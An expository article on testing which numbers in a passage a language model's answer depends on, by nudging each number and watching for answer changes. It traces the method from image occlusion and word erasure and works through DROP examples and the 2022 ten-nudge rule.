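# Nudging the numbers in a passage to find which ones a language model's answer depends on

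## What the test asks, and what a changed answer can mean

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. When people give a model a passage and a question about it, the passage often contains more numbers than the question needs. One way to find out which numbers the answer depends on is to change each of them slightly, one at a time, and ask again. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2022) proposed this test in *Reflection of Thought* as the first step of a longer method for getting arithmetic right. They count a number as essential if changing it slightly, for example from 98.5 to 98.6, changes the model's prediction.

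Passages with more numbers than a question needs are easy to find. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) collected 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages for *DROP*. They searched for passages dense in numbers, including some with at least twenty. For 350 of the questions, they marked the stretches of text needed to answer and found an average of 2.18 such stretches per question.

One of their passages summarises an American football game. Matt Prater of Denver kicks a field goal from 43 yards. John Kasay of Carolina ties the game from 39 yards, scores again from 44 yards to close the half, and seals the win from 42 yards in the fourth quarter. Suppose the question is the total length of Prater's field goal and Kasay's fourth-quarter field goal. The answer is 43 + 42 = 85 yards, which doesn't depend on the 39 or the 44.

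The 43 and the 42 are operands, numbers that enter the calculation. "Fourth" is a number too, but nobody adds it to anything. It picks out which of Kasay's three kicks the question is about, which makes it a look-up number. A nudge is a small change to one number in the input that leaves everything else as it was, and a flip is a change in the model's answer after an edit to its input. A model that reads the passage properly should flip on some of these nudges and not on others:

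| Number in the passage | Role | Nudge | Correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 (Prater) | operand | 44 | 86 |
| 39 (Kasay ties the game) | none | 40 | 85 |
| 44 (Kasay closes the half) | none | 45 | 85 |
| fourth (quarter) | look-up number | third | the passage no longer gives one |
| 42 (Kasay seals the win) | operand | 43 | 86 |

A number's role depends on the question. Dua and colleagues print this passage with the question of which kicker made the most field goals, and for that question all the distances are idle. Years are usually look-up numbers, but they are operands in another of their questions, which is how long after a marriage a man inherited a title. The marriage was in 1543 and the inheritance in 1553, so the answer is 1553 − 1543 = 10 years.

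Attribution is the general task of scoring each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines it for any division of the text, from whole documents down to single words, so it can also be applied to numbers. A common method is erasure, which means deleting, masking or randomly replacing part of the input to see how the output changes. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) did this with words. Deleting a number, however, can make the question unanswerable, as deleting the 42 does here. Nudging it to 43 avoids this problem and changes the correct answer from 85 to 86.

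The tester needs only the model's input and output. Some other attribution methods use the model's internals, such as gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the network's internal representation of the text, or attention weights, which record how heavily the network draws on one token when it processes another. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that companies that sell access to their models through an interface expose neither. Anyone who can send a prompt, however, can edit it. The drawback is that the test requires repeated queries. Five numbers with one nudge each take six queries, counting the original, and twenty numbers with ten nudges each, the count in the 2022 procedure, take 201.

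### Two ways to score a nudge

Write x for the original input, xᵢ′ for the input after a nudge to number i, and a(x) for the model's answer to x. The yes-or-no score is

Fᵢ = 1 if a(xᵢ′) ≠ a(x), and 0 otherwise.

The score shows whether the answer differs after number i changes. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) use a score of this form in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, taking the number the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The size of the change in the answer doesn't affect the score, so moves from 85 to 86 and from 85 to 3 both score 1. They chose this score because they believe language models fail to capture that numbers lie on a continuous scale, so the distance between two answers may mean little.

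The graded score follows the probability of the original answer. With a standing for a(x),

Dᵢ = P(a | x) − P(a | xᵢ′).

The score for a number is how far the probability of the original answer falls when that number is nudged. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses the same subtraction for deleted text, and a nudge can replace the deletion. Suppose a model gives the answer "85" a probability of 0.90 at first, 0.15 after the 42 becomes 43, and 0.88 after the 39 becomes 40. The score is 0.75 for the 42 and 0.02 for the 39.

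The graded score can be large without a flip, or small with one. If the probability of "85" falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the graded score is 0.30, but the answer doesn't flip because "85" is still the most likely. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and another answer becomes the most likely, the answer flips even though the graded score is only 0.02.

There are also several ways to measure the fall in probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues subtract logarithms, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.15 becomes about 1.79. Stolfo and colleagues divide the fall by the new probability, which gives (0.90 − 0.15) / 0.15 = 5, and average the result with the matching rise for the new correct answer. The choice matters most for answers that were already improbable. A fall from 0.010 to 0.001 is only 0.009 by plain subtraction but 2.30 in logarithms, which is more than the 1.79 for the fall from 0.90 to 0.15.

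The test can track either the correct answer or the answer the model gave. Li and colleagues track the probability of the correct label, as do Stolfo and colleagues in their graded score. The formula above tracks the model's own answer, right or wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give reasons to prefer this when the aim is to explain the model. Wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones, and using correct labels brings in people's ideas of what the model should have done.

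Calculating the graded score requires probabilities, which some services withhold. According to an error message reproduced in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The tester can still ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears.

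### Required, depended on, used correctly

The test measures only whether the model's answer depends on a number. A flip doesn't establish that the question requires the number or that the model uses it correctly.

Suppose the model picks the wrong one of Kasay's kicks and computes 43 + 44 = 87. Changing the 44 to 45 changes the answer to 88, so the test marks the 44. Changing the 42 has no effect, so the test leaves it unmarked, even though the question requires it. Both results correctly describe this model. Neither is a false flag, which would be a marked number whose value doesn't affect the answer, or a miss, which would be an unmarked number whose value does. The mistake is the model's, and the test exposes it, provided that nobody reads the marked numbers as a list of what the question needs.

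A correct answer can also come from somewhere other than the passage. In another of Dua and colleagues' passages, a painting sold for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million. The question is how far the price exceeded the estimate, and the answer is 16.3 − 12 = 4.3 million. Nudging the price to $16.4 million changes the correct answer to $4.4 million, but a model that learned about the sale in training may still answer $4.3 million. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, describe this ambiguity for erasure, where a low score can mean either that the text is irrelevant or that the model's weights already hold the same information. The painting question also repeats the $12 million estimate, so if a tester nudges the estimate only in the passage, the model can still take the old figure from the question.

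A model can also find the right numbers but use them incorrectly. If it subtracts where it should add, it gets 43 − 42 = 1 instead of 85. Raising the 43 by one changes the answer to 2, and raising the 42 by one changes it to 0, so the test marks exactly the two operands even though the answer is wrong. Arithmetic errors can have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues list some from the models they tested, including a question about three field goals where the model answered 111113 instead of 23 + 54 + 46 = 123.

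A changed answer therefore doesn't show that the model used the number correctly. Stolfo and colleagues give the example of a man who has 12 trees and plants 13 more, for a total of 25. If the 12 becomes 13, the answer should become 26, but a model that answers 27 has also changed its answer. They also make result-preserving changes, which alter the numbers but not the correct answer, as when 12 + 13 becomes 10 + 15, and there it is a fault if the model's answer changes.

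Several papers distinguish what a model should use from what it does use. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and they warn that an explanation can be one without being the other. DeYoung and colleagues make the same point about evidence marked by human readers. An explanation that matches this evidence does not show that the model relied on it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues separate the sources that cause a statement from the sources that support it. When a model misreads a fact, a search for support may find nothing, while a search for causes should find the misread fact. The 44 in 43 + 44 = 87 is an example.

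Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that the right way to assign importance to a model's inputs depends on the purpose. They trained a simple model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. One method still gave body mass index some importance because it is correlated with the other measurements. A second method, which changes inputs independently of one another as a nudge does, gave it none. The first result is useful for studying mortality but misleading about the model.

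Under the second way, an input gets zero credit if changing it never changes the output, whatever its value and whatever the values of all the other inputs. A nudge tests only one new value, or a few close to the original, with the rest of the passage fixed. A changed answer therefore shows, once chance is ruled out, that the answer depends on the number, while an unchanged answer shows only that these particular changes made no difference. Neither result reveals how the model calculated its answer. No method observes that directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes checking faithfulness as an open problem, with different indirect measures leading to different conclusions.

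### When the same input gives two answers

Everything so far has treated a(x) as one fixed answer, which for most language models it is not. What the network computes is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the usual formula. If zⱼ is the network's raw score for token j, the probability of that token is

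pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting known as the temperature. A low temperature favours the front-runner. Two tokens whose odds are 9 to 1 at T = 1 have odds of 81 to 1 at T = 0.5. At zero, by convention, the program always takes the likeliest token.

This randomness can make the nudge test flag numbers that don't affect the answer. If the model answers 85 nine times in ten and 87 otherwise, two answers to the same unchanged passage will differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A tester who compares one answer before a nudge with one answer after it will therefore see a change in nearly a fifth of cases where the nudge had no effect. The risk of a false flag grows as more numbers are tested. If a passage has eighteen numbers that don't affect the answer, and the tester nudges each of them once and compares every result with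 the same original answer, the chance of at least one false flag is about 86 per cent.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers more repeatable, but not fully, and the setting is not always available. OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes. Anthropic's developer documentation warns that results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0. *GYROval* (2026) recounts a demonstration in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The company's explanation, quoted by the developer Simon Willison, is that a server processes requests in batches whose size varies with how busy the server is, and the results vary with the batch size. People who run a model on their own machines can remove this variation. LMSYS's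 *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that makes even randomly drawn answers repeatable, with an average slowdown of about 34 per cent.

A tester who sees only sampled answers has to repeat the question. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, argue that a single pair of answers is never enough and that the tester should compare distributions. They draw many answers to the original input and many to the edited one, measure how similar the original answers are to each other, and check whether the answers to the edited input are any less similar to them. Free-text answers have to be compared by meaning, since two differently worded sentences can give the same advice. For numerical answers, counting how often each one appears is usually enough. If the model answers 85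 in 90 of 100 runs before a nudge and in 88 of 100 after it, the difference is well within chance. If the count falls to 12 instead, the nudge changed the model's answers.

The same caution applies to the flip rate, the share of edited inputs on which the answer changes. A flip rate of 20 per cent means little until the tester knows how often the answer changes after control edits, which keep the meaning of the text.

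## The earlier method: erasing parts of images and sentences

The nudge test descends from a way of examining image classifiers, which are networks that assign a picture a probability for each label on a fixed list. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know whether a classifier that labels a photograph correctly is responding to the object or to its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the classifier's output at every position, a technique called occlusion.

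They drew two maps for each photograph. One shows the probability of the correct label at each position of the square, and the other shows the most likely label. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowers the probability of "pomeranian", and if the ball is still visible, the most likely label becomes "tennis ball". The two maps closely resemble the graded score and the yes-or-no score for a nudge, with positions of the square in place of numbers.

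In another photograph, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responds to the text on a car, but the classifier's output is most sensitive to the wheel. It helps to measure the output directly because the strongest feature can point to the wrong part of the picture.

In 2014 Bolei Zhou and others covered parts of images with patches of random pixel values instead of a grey square, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). Most of the later criticism of erasure is about what replaces the erased part.

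### Grading a heatmap by destroying what it marks

By 2015 researchers had several methods for producing heatmaps, pictures that mark how important each pixel was to a classifier's decision. The methods gave different maps for the same image, and researchers had no agreed way to tell which was better. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed a test called region perturbation, which destroys the regions that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how fast the classifier's score falls. The test only grades heatmaps made by other methods.

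The procedure runs as follows:

1. A heatmapping method ranks regions of 9 × 9 pixels from most to least relevant to the label that the classifier predicted.
2. The tester replaces every pixel in the top region with a random value and records the classifier's new score for that label.
3. The tester does the same to the second region, leaving the first one destroyed, and carries on for 100 regions. Each region covers 0.157 per cent of the image, so by the end 15.7 per cent of it has gone.
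4. Because the replacement values are random, the tester repeats the process ten times.

Samek and colleagues did this for 5,040 images from each of three datasets, which comes to about five million runs of the classifier for each ranking on each dataset. In the journal version of the paper (2017), they explain that they chose the 9 × 9 size because it lets 100 steps reach a significant part of the image and because it roughly matches the size of the filters inside the networks.

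To turn the results into one number, write f for the classifier's score, x⁽⁰⁾ for the original image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the image after k regions have gone. With L steps in all, the area over the perturbation curve is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all images in the dataset. The sum adds up how far the score has fallen at each step, so an early fall counts many times over.

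Suppose there are only three regions, and destroying them one at a time takes the score from 0.90 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The falls from the starting score are 0, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, which average 0.425. If destroying the same regions in the opposite order takes the score from 0.90 to 0.85, 0.70 and 0.20, the final score is the same, but the average fall is only about 0.24. The first ranking is better because it starts with the regions whose destruction lowers the score most.

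When Zhou and colleagues introduced their number test in 2022, they credited this work as an inspiration. They describe the earlier method as measuring how far the classifier's score drops after erasing each pixel, which is a better description of occlusion. In region perturbation the changes accumulate, so the drop after fifty regions is the combined effect of all fifty, and no region gets its own score.

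The difference matters for repeated numbers, like the $12 million estimate for the painting, which appeared in both the passage and the question. A procedure that changed one number after another without restoring them would eventually change both copies. The nudge test restores each number before changing the next. This makes the result easy to interpret, but the test cannot detect this kind of repetition because it never changes both copies at once.

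### Sensitivity and relevance

Samek and colleagues used their measure to compare three kinds of heatmap. The comparison depended on the distinction between what would change a classifier's decision and what supports it, and this distinction applies directly to nudges.

A sensitivity map gives each pixel p the size of the score's derivatives with respect to the pixel's three colour values:

hₚ = ‖ ( ∂f/∂xₚ,red , ∂f/∂xₚ,green , ∂f/∂xₚ,blue ) ‖

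This is how quickly the score would change if the pixel changed by a tiny amount. It shows, for example, which changes would make the image look more like a car or less like one, but not which parts of the image are evidence of a car.

A relevance map is meant to show the second of these. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Samek and colleagues favoured, starts from the classifier's score and works backwards through the network. At each layer it divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. The pixels' shares hₚ add up to the original score f(x), so Σₚ hₚ = f(x). Some shares can be negative. For example, when the method is applied to the score for 9 on an image of a 3, the pixels in the gap at the upper left, where a 9 would have a closed loop, get negative shares.

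A score can be sensitive to an input that contributes nothing to it. Suppose the score is f = 5a + b, with a = 0 and b = 80. The score is five times as sensitive to a as to b, but all 80 points come from b. The 2017 article gives a similar example with a photograph of a scooter. The score is notably sensitive to the street, although the street is not very indicative of a scooter. The score would change if something scooter-like appeared on the street, but nothing like that is there.

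The relevance maps had the largest area on all three datasets. Deconvolution, another technique from Zeiler and Fergus's paper, came second. It projects activity inside the network back onto the pixels. Sensitivity maps came last, and on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, they did worse than destroying regions in random order.

With the same classifier, the sensitivity maps beat random order on another set of scenes, MIT Places, at least over the first steps. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's training on MIT Places. The SUN397 photographs were outside its training data, so the derivatives there describe small local variations in a function that training had never properly fitted.

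The comparison was not quite even. Some of the same researchers had invented relevance propagation, and they acknowledge that sensitivity analysis addresses a slightly different problem. A map scores well on their measure if it finds regions where any change at all will destroy the prediction, whereas a derivative describes one particular direction of change. The SUN397 result is therefore good evidence that sensitivity maps are poor at locating support for a decision, but not that they fail to measure sensitivity.

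Nudging a number slightly measures something closer to sensitivity than to erasure. Suppose a football team scores 0, 14, 7 and 3 points in the four quarters, for a total of 24. The 0 contributes nothing to the total, but nudging it to 1 makes the total 25, so the test marks it. The test can also miss a number that contributes to the answer. If the question is whether a 43-yard kick was longer than a 39-yard kick, the 43 is half of the reason for the answer, but nudging it to 44 doesn't change the answer.

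Sensitivity is the right thing to look for in addition and subtraction, because changing any operand, even a zero, changes the correct total.

A nudge also differs from a derivative because it involves running the model on a new passage, while a derivative describes the model only at the original input. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) stress in their survey, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, that language models work on discrete tokens, unlike the continuous pixel values of an image. The numbers 42 and 43 are close in value, but they are usually different tokens, so changing one to the other isn't a small step for the network. It replaces the whole internal vector at that position. The failure of derivatives on unfamiliar photographs therefore doesn't carry over directly to nudges.

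### From pixels to words

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky brought erasure to language in 2016. They applied it at several levels, from whole words down to single dimensions of a word's vector, which they set to zero. They tested word erasure mainly on sentiment analysis, where a model judges how positive or negative a film review is. They measured a word's importance by the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label when they erased the word.

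Li and colleagues compared three networks and found that the more accurate ones depended more on words that carry sentiment. The average importance of "greatest", measured by erasing the word, was 9.46 in the best network and 0.74 in the worst.

Some words had negative importance, meaning the network did better without them. One review praises a film as "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". "Bonehead" on its own sounds like an insult, and erasing it made the correct label more likely. In another review, which advises readers to skip work to see the film, the misleading word was "skip". A yes-or-no score would miss many of these cases.

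Erasing one word at a time can miss repeated evidence, as can nudging one number at a time. If a hotel review complains about the room in three places, deleting any one complaint may change nothing. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Trying every combination takes too long for all but the shortest texts, so they trained a second model to choose the words, rewarding it more for changing the label with fewer deletions. Shapley values also help account for repeated evidence, by averaging a word's effect over many combinations of the others.

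Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Awakening Latent Grounding from Pretrained Language Models for Semantic Parsing*, used erasure to match the words of a question to the columns of a database. In "Where is the youngest teacher from?", the word "where" refers to a column called *hometown* and "youngest" refers to *age*. Marking such pairs by hand is expensive. The team had only the correct database query for each question, which shows the columns the question refers to but not the words that refer to them.

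Their method, erasing-then-awakening, has three steps. They first train a module on top of a language model to predict, for each column, the probability that the question mentions it. Next they replace each word of the question in turn with the placeholder that the language model uses for unknown words, and record how far the probability falls. In their illustration, replacing "stadium" lowers the probability for the column *Venue* from 0.92 to 0.65, a difference of 0.27. In general, the difference for word n and column k is

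Δₙₖ = lₖ · max(0, pₖ − p̂ₙₖ)

where pₖ is the probability before the replacement, p̂ₙₖ is the probability after it, and lₖ is 1 if the correct query uses the column and 0 if it does not. Increases count as zero.

In the third step, they train another module to do the matching, using these differences in place of human labels. The module gives each word a share αₙₖ of the match for column k, and training maximises Σₙ Σₖ Δₙₖ · log αₙₖ. The more the probability fell when they erased a word, the more this sum increases when the module gives that word a larger share.

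The third step was essential. Liu and colleagues also tried using the raw differences as the answer on a set of questions called SQUALL, but the matches were poor however they rescaled the values. Most of the differences were small, and they were too similar to separate the right words from the wrong ones.

On Spider-L, another set of questions, the trained module scored 82.5 for columns, slightly ahead of the 82.3 scored by a system that had learned from matches marked by people. The score is F1, which combines the share of proposed matches that are right with the share of right matches that the system finds. On SQUALL the module was behind, with 69.0 against 75.8.

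To check whether the added modules accounted for the whole result, the team repeated the SQUALL experiment with a language model of the same design but random weights. It scored about 40, while simple string matching scores 59.4. Most of the knowledge therefore came from the trained language model, and the second module made faint differences usable.

The 2021 work is a slightly awkward precedent for the 2022 number test, which keeps only the middle step and trains nothing on the results. That makes the test close to the version that worked badly for words. Qian Liu, who led the 2021 work, also co-authored the 2022 paper, which cites the earlier work as an application of the pixel methods to language.

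This approach may work better with numbers. If the word "stadium" is erased from a question, the question may still be obviously about venues, so the probability falls only a little. If a model is doing a sum, nudging an operand should change its answer to the new total, and detecting that change doesn't require a second module.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Erasing part of an input can make it unlike the data the model learned from, as when a photograph has a grey square in it or a sentence is missing a word. If the output then changes, the cause may be the lost information or the unusual input, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

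Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much an image's strangeness can affect a classifier. They took ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with a constant value. A classifier trained on intact photographs got 0.5 per cent of the damaged ones right. New classifiers trained on damaged photographs got 63.53 per cent right, compared with 76.68 per cent for classifiers trained and tested on intact ones. Most of the useful information had therefore survived in the remaining tenth of the pixels, and the first classifier failed mainly because the damaged photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

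They also built a small artificial case in which each example had sixteen inputs and only four, known in advance, carried any information. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the twelve useless ones at the top, and removed them from the top down. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all twelve useless inputs were gone. In the terms used for numbers, the test without retraining had produced false flags.

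The same thing happened with real heatmaps. Three common methods based on derivatives seemed to find important pixels when Hooker and colleagues did not retrain the classifier. When they retrained it after each removal, these methods did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse. Two methods that combine the maps from many noisy copies of an image did much better than random.

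Samek and colleagues explained in the 2017 article that they chose random pixel values partly to see how the classifier behaves on inputs unlike real photographs. Filling the hole with something realistic would require a second model, whose assumptions could bias the result. Their choice is reasonable for learning how a classifier behaves in general, but less helpful for learning what it used in one ordinary photograph.

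Retraining also has a serious drawback, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, because it replaces the model under study. *GANMEX* (2020) explains that region perturbation measures one particular model, while removing features and retraining measures a series of new models and reveals more about which features matter in the dataset.

A trained network can rely on an input that its task does not require. Li and colleagues found that a single dimension, the 31st, in one widely used set of word vectors dominated almost every task they tried. When they removed it and retrained the networks, the 26th became dominant. With both removed, the retrained networks performed as well as before. A test based on retraining would correctly show that the tasks did not require the 31st dimension, but it would miss that the original networks relied on it.

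The retraining test may also favour some heatmaps just because they are blurry. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports this as a persistent bias, and an earlier result is consistent with it. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), two methods that produce smooth maps scored slightly higher, and the researchers' own method caught up when they smoothed its map.

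Retraining a large language model for every number in a passage is impractical, but these experiments show that a changed output after an erasure can be misleading.

An unchanged output can be misleading too. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a method they called input reduction. They repeatedly deleted the least important remaining word of a question, stopping just before the model's answer changed. One passage says that Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to the word "did", yet the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

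Across that dataset of reading questions, the reduced versions averaged 2.27 words. People given the original questions scored 80.58 on average, while those given the reduced ones scored 31.72.

One instructive example is a passage about where two American football teams practised before the Super Bowl. The Panthers used San Jose State's facility and the Broncos used Stanford University. When the question was where the Broncos practised, the method erased the word "Broncos" first. The question then had no answer, since it could be about either team, but the model still answered "Stanford University" with about the same confidence.

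Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model's overconfidence rather than to a fault in the test. The model really was ignoring "Broncos", so the word's low score was correct. But the model's confidence stays high on inputs that make no sense, because its training never taught it to be unsure about them. When the researchers gave the models extra training to be uncertain about reduced questions, the average length at which reduction stopped rose from 2.27 words to 4.97, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall.

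They also found that the scores are unstable, so deleting one word can change how the remaining words rank. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the lowest-scoring word was deleted.

These models were small by the standards of 2026, and the exact figures won't hold for current ones. Erasure is still a normal way to check attributions, but researchers differ in what they put in the gap. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the most influential tokens with whitespace and measures the drop in accuracy and confidence. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) blurs regions of an image and swaps words of the question for padding tokens, in up to twenty groups to save time. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deleting tokens can make the input unlike the training data, and that many programs therefore substitute a neutral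 token to keep the length stable. Even with this substitution, the text has a gap where the original token was.

### Putting a nearby number in the gap

Numbers are easier to replace well than words or patches of pixels, because another number would nearly always fit. If the 42-yard field goal in the football passage becomes a 43-yard one, the sentence is still grammatical, stays the same length, and could have appeared in a real match report. It should not be unusual input for a model trained on thousands of such reports. If the answer changes, unusual input is therefore a much less likely explanation than it would be after a deletion.

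Nudging also tests whether the answer depends on a number's value rather than just its presence. Suppose the question is how many field goals Kasay kicked in that game, and the answer is three. Deleting the 39 from "39-yard field goal" damages the phrase, and a model might stop counting that kick and answer two. The tester would then flag the 39, although its value doesn't affect the count. Changing the 39 to 40 keeps all three field goals readable, so the model's answer is unlikely to change.

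This deals with only part of the objection, because nudged passages can be strange in other ways. If a passage gives someone's year of birth, age at marriage and year of marriage, changing any one of the three makes the passage inconsistent, even though it still reads smoothly. A model might then rely on the two figures that the tester left alone. Nudging can also produce impossible counts. Changing 98.5 to 98.6 looks natural, but the same step would turn a family's 3 children into 3.1.

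Some numbers are also more familiar to a model than others. Zhou and colleagues observe that the models of 2022 could not consistently get both 512 + 128 and 513 + 129 right. The numbers in the first sum are powers of two, which are common in writing about computers, and a nudge of one turns both into less familiar numbers. For an operand, this does little harm to the test because the answer should change anyway, though the new answer may well be wrong.

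The remaining difficulty is that a nudge, which keeps the passage natural by barely changing the number, can be too small to change an answer that depends on that number. In the comparison of the 43-yard and 39-yard kicks, the answer depends on the 43 but not on its last digit. Changing the 43 to 12 would flip the answer, but it would also make the passage somewhat unnatural, which the nudge was meant to avoid. A 12-yard field goal is impossible in American football because the goalposts stand ten yards behind the goal line and the kicker stands several yards behind the ball.

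## Nudging each number ten times: the 2022 procedure

Zhou and colleagues designed their number test as a step towards better arithmetic. Language models in 2022 were fairly good at interpreting questions but much worse at calculating the answers. In a preliminary experiment, the team gave GPT-3, a large OpenAI model, ten to twenty worked sums and then a new sum of the same form. It was reliable with small whole numbers, but its accuracy fell as the numbers gained digits or decimal places and as the sums gained operands.

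Their method, SOLIS (from "solving linear systems"), therefore gives the model only easy arithmetic. It finds the operands by nudging, replaces them with small whole numbers, asks the question again several times, and works out which formula fits the answers. An ordinary program then applies that formula to the original numbers. SOLIS needs no training or access to the model's internals, so the team could use it on GPT-3 as well as on models they ran themselves.

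Nudging keeps the search for a formula manageable by narrowing down the operands. SOLIS solves an equation with 2ⁿ⁺¹ unknown coefficients for n operands, which is 8 for two operands, 64 for five and 2,097,152 for twenty. Some DROP passages contain at least twenty numbers.

### The rule

The example of 98.5 becoming 98.6 suggests one nudge per number. The full rule, in an appendix to the paper, uses ten. For each number x in the passage, the tester runs the model on ten altered passages, with x replaced by

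x + k · 10ᵖ, for k = −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

where p marks the place of the last digit: 0 for whole numbers, −1 for tenths, and so on. The values for 98.5 run from 98.0 to 99.0, and those for a 43-yard field goal run from 38 to 48. Everything else in the passage stays the same.

Because the step is tied to the last digit, a family with 3 children never ends up with 3.1, but it can end up with −2, since the values for 3 run from −2 to 8. A nudge can change 12 by more than 40 per cent, but it changes a figure in the tens of millions by only a tiny fraction of one per cent.

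The test keeps a number if the ten runs give "≥ 3 different prediction numbers out of 10". This wording allows two readings. Write a for the model's original answer and aₖ for its answer after nudge k. The tester could count distinct answers and keep the number if

the set { a₋₅, …, a₋₁, a₁, …, a₅ } has at least three members,

or count flips and keep it if

aₖ ≠ a for at least three values of k.

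The two counts often agree, but neither is always the stricter. Suppose the original answer is 85:

| Answers after ten nudges | Distinct answers | Flips | Kept by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 every time | 1 | 0 | neither count |
| 85 eight times, 87 once, 58 once | 3 | 2 | distinct answers only |
| 85 six times, 86 four times | 2 | 4 | flips only |
| ten different totals, none of them 85 | 10 | 10 | both counts |

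Either way, one stray answer isn't enough to mark a number, which gives some protection against false flags.

The choice can matter on a real passage, such as one in DROP about a diocese with 22,000 church members in 12 parishes. The question is roughly how many members each parish has. The correct answer is 22,000 / 12 = 1,833.33, and the model answered 1833. Nudging the 12 gives values from 7 to 17, which move the correct answer from about 3,143 down to about 1,294, so both counts keep the 12. Nudging the 22,000 gives values from 21,995 to 22,005, which only move the correct answer between 1,832.92 and 1,833.75.

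The result depends on how the model removes the decimals. If it rounds to the nearest whole number, it will answer 1833 six times and 1834 four times. Counting flips then keeps the 22,000, but counting distinct answers drops it. If the model cuts the decimals off, it will answer 1832 once and 1833 nine times, and both counts drop the 22,000 even though the question needs it.

A passage with 20 numbers takes 200 nudged runs. DROP's development set, which researchers use to check models before the final test, has 9,536 questions. If each came with 20 numbers, the nudging alone would take about 1.9 million runs. That's feasible for a small model on one's own machines, but expensive with a model whose provider charges for every call.

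### Visitors to Bangkok

Among the errors that Zhou and colleagues collected is one about tourism. The passage, citing Thailand's Department of Tourism, puts Bangkok's visitors in 2010 at 26,861,095 from Thailand itself and 11,361,808 from abroad. The question is how many more Thai visitors there were. The correct answer is

26,861,095 − 11,361,808 = 15,499,287

and the model answered 499287.

The six digits it gave are correct, but the 15 in front of them is missing. The models that the team trained on DROP wrote numbers from the last digit to the first, because carrying runs in that direction. If one of those models gave this answer, it subtracted six columns correctly and then stopped two digits early. The answer would still score zero, because Dua and colleagues give no credit when the number in an answer is wrong.

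Here is what four of the ten nudges to each visitor figure should do:

| k | Thai visitors | Correct difference | Foreign visitors | Correct difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 26,861,090 | 15,499,282 | 11,361,803 | 15,499,292 |
| −1 | 26,861,094 | 15,499,286 | 11,361,807 | 15,499,288 |
| +1 | 26,861,096 | 15,499,288 | 11,361,809 | 15,499,286 |
| +5 | 26,861,100 | 15,499,292 | 11,361,813 | 15,499,282 |

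If the model keeps dropping the leading 15, its answers to the nudged Thai figures will be 499282, 499286, 499288 and 499292. All four are wrong, but they differ from one another and from 499287. Ten nudges to each visitor figure would produce ten different wrong answers, so the test would keep both figures under either count.

So the test finds the operands even though the answer is wrong, as it did for the model that subtracted one field goal from another instead of adding them. The test can still work when the errors are haphazard, provided the model makes the same mistake every time it does the same calculation. Nudging a number the model doesn't use leaves the calculation unchanged, so the model gives the same wrong answer.

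But the kind of error matters. In the Bangkok example, the model loses digits at the front of the number, and the nudges change digits at the back. If it lost digits at the back instead, the test would miss the operands, because a model that answered "about 15.5 million" after every nudge would get the same result as one that did not use either figure.

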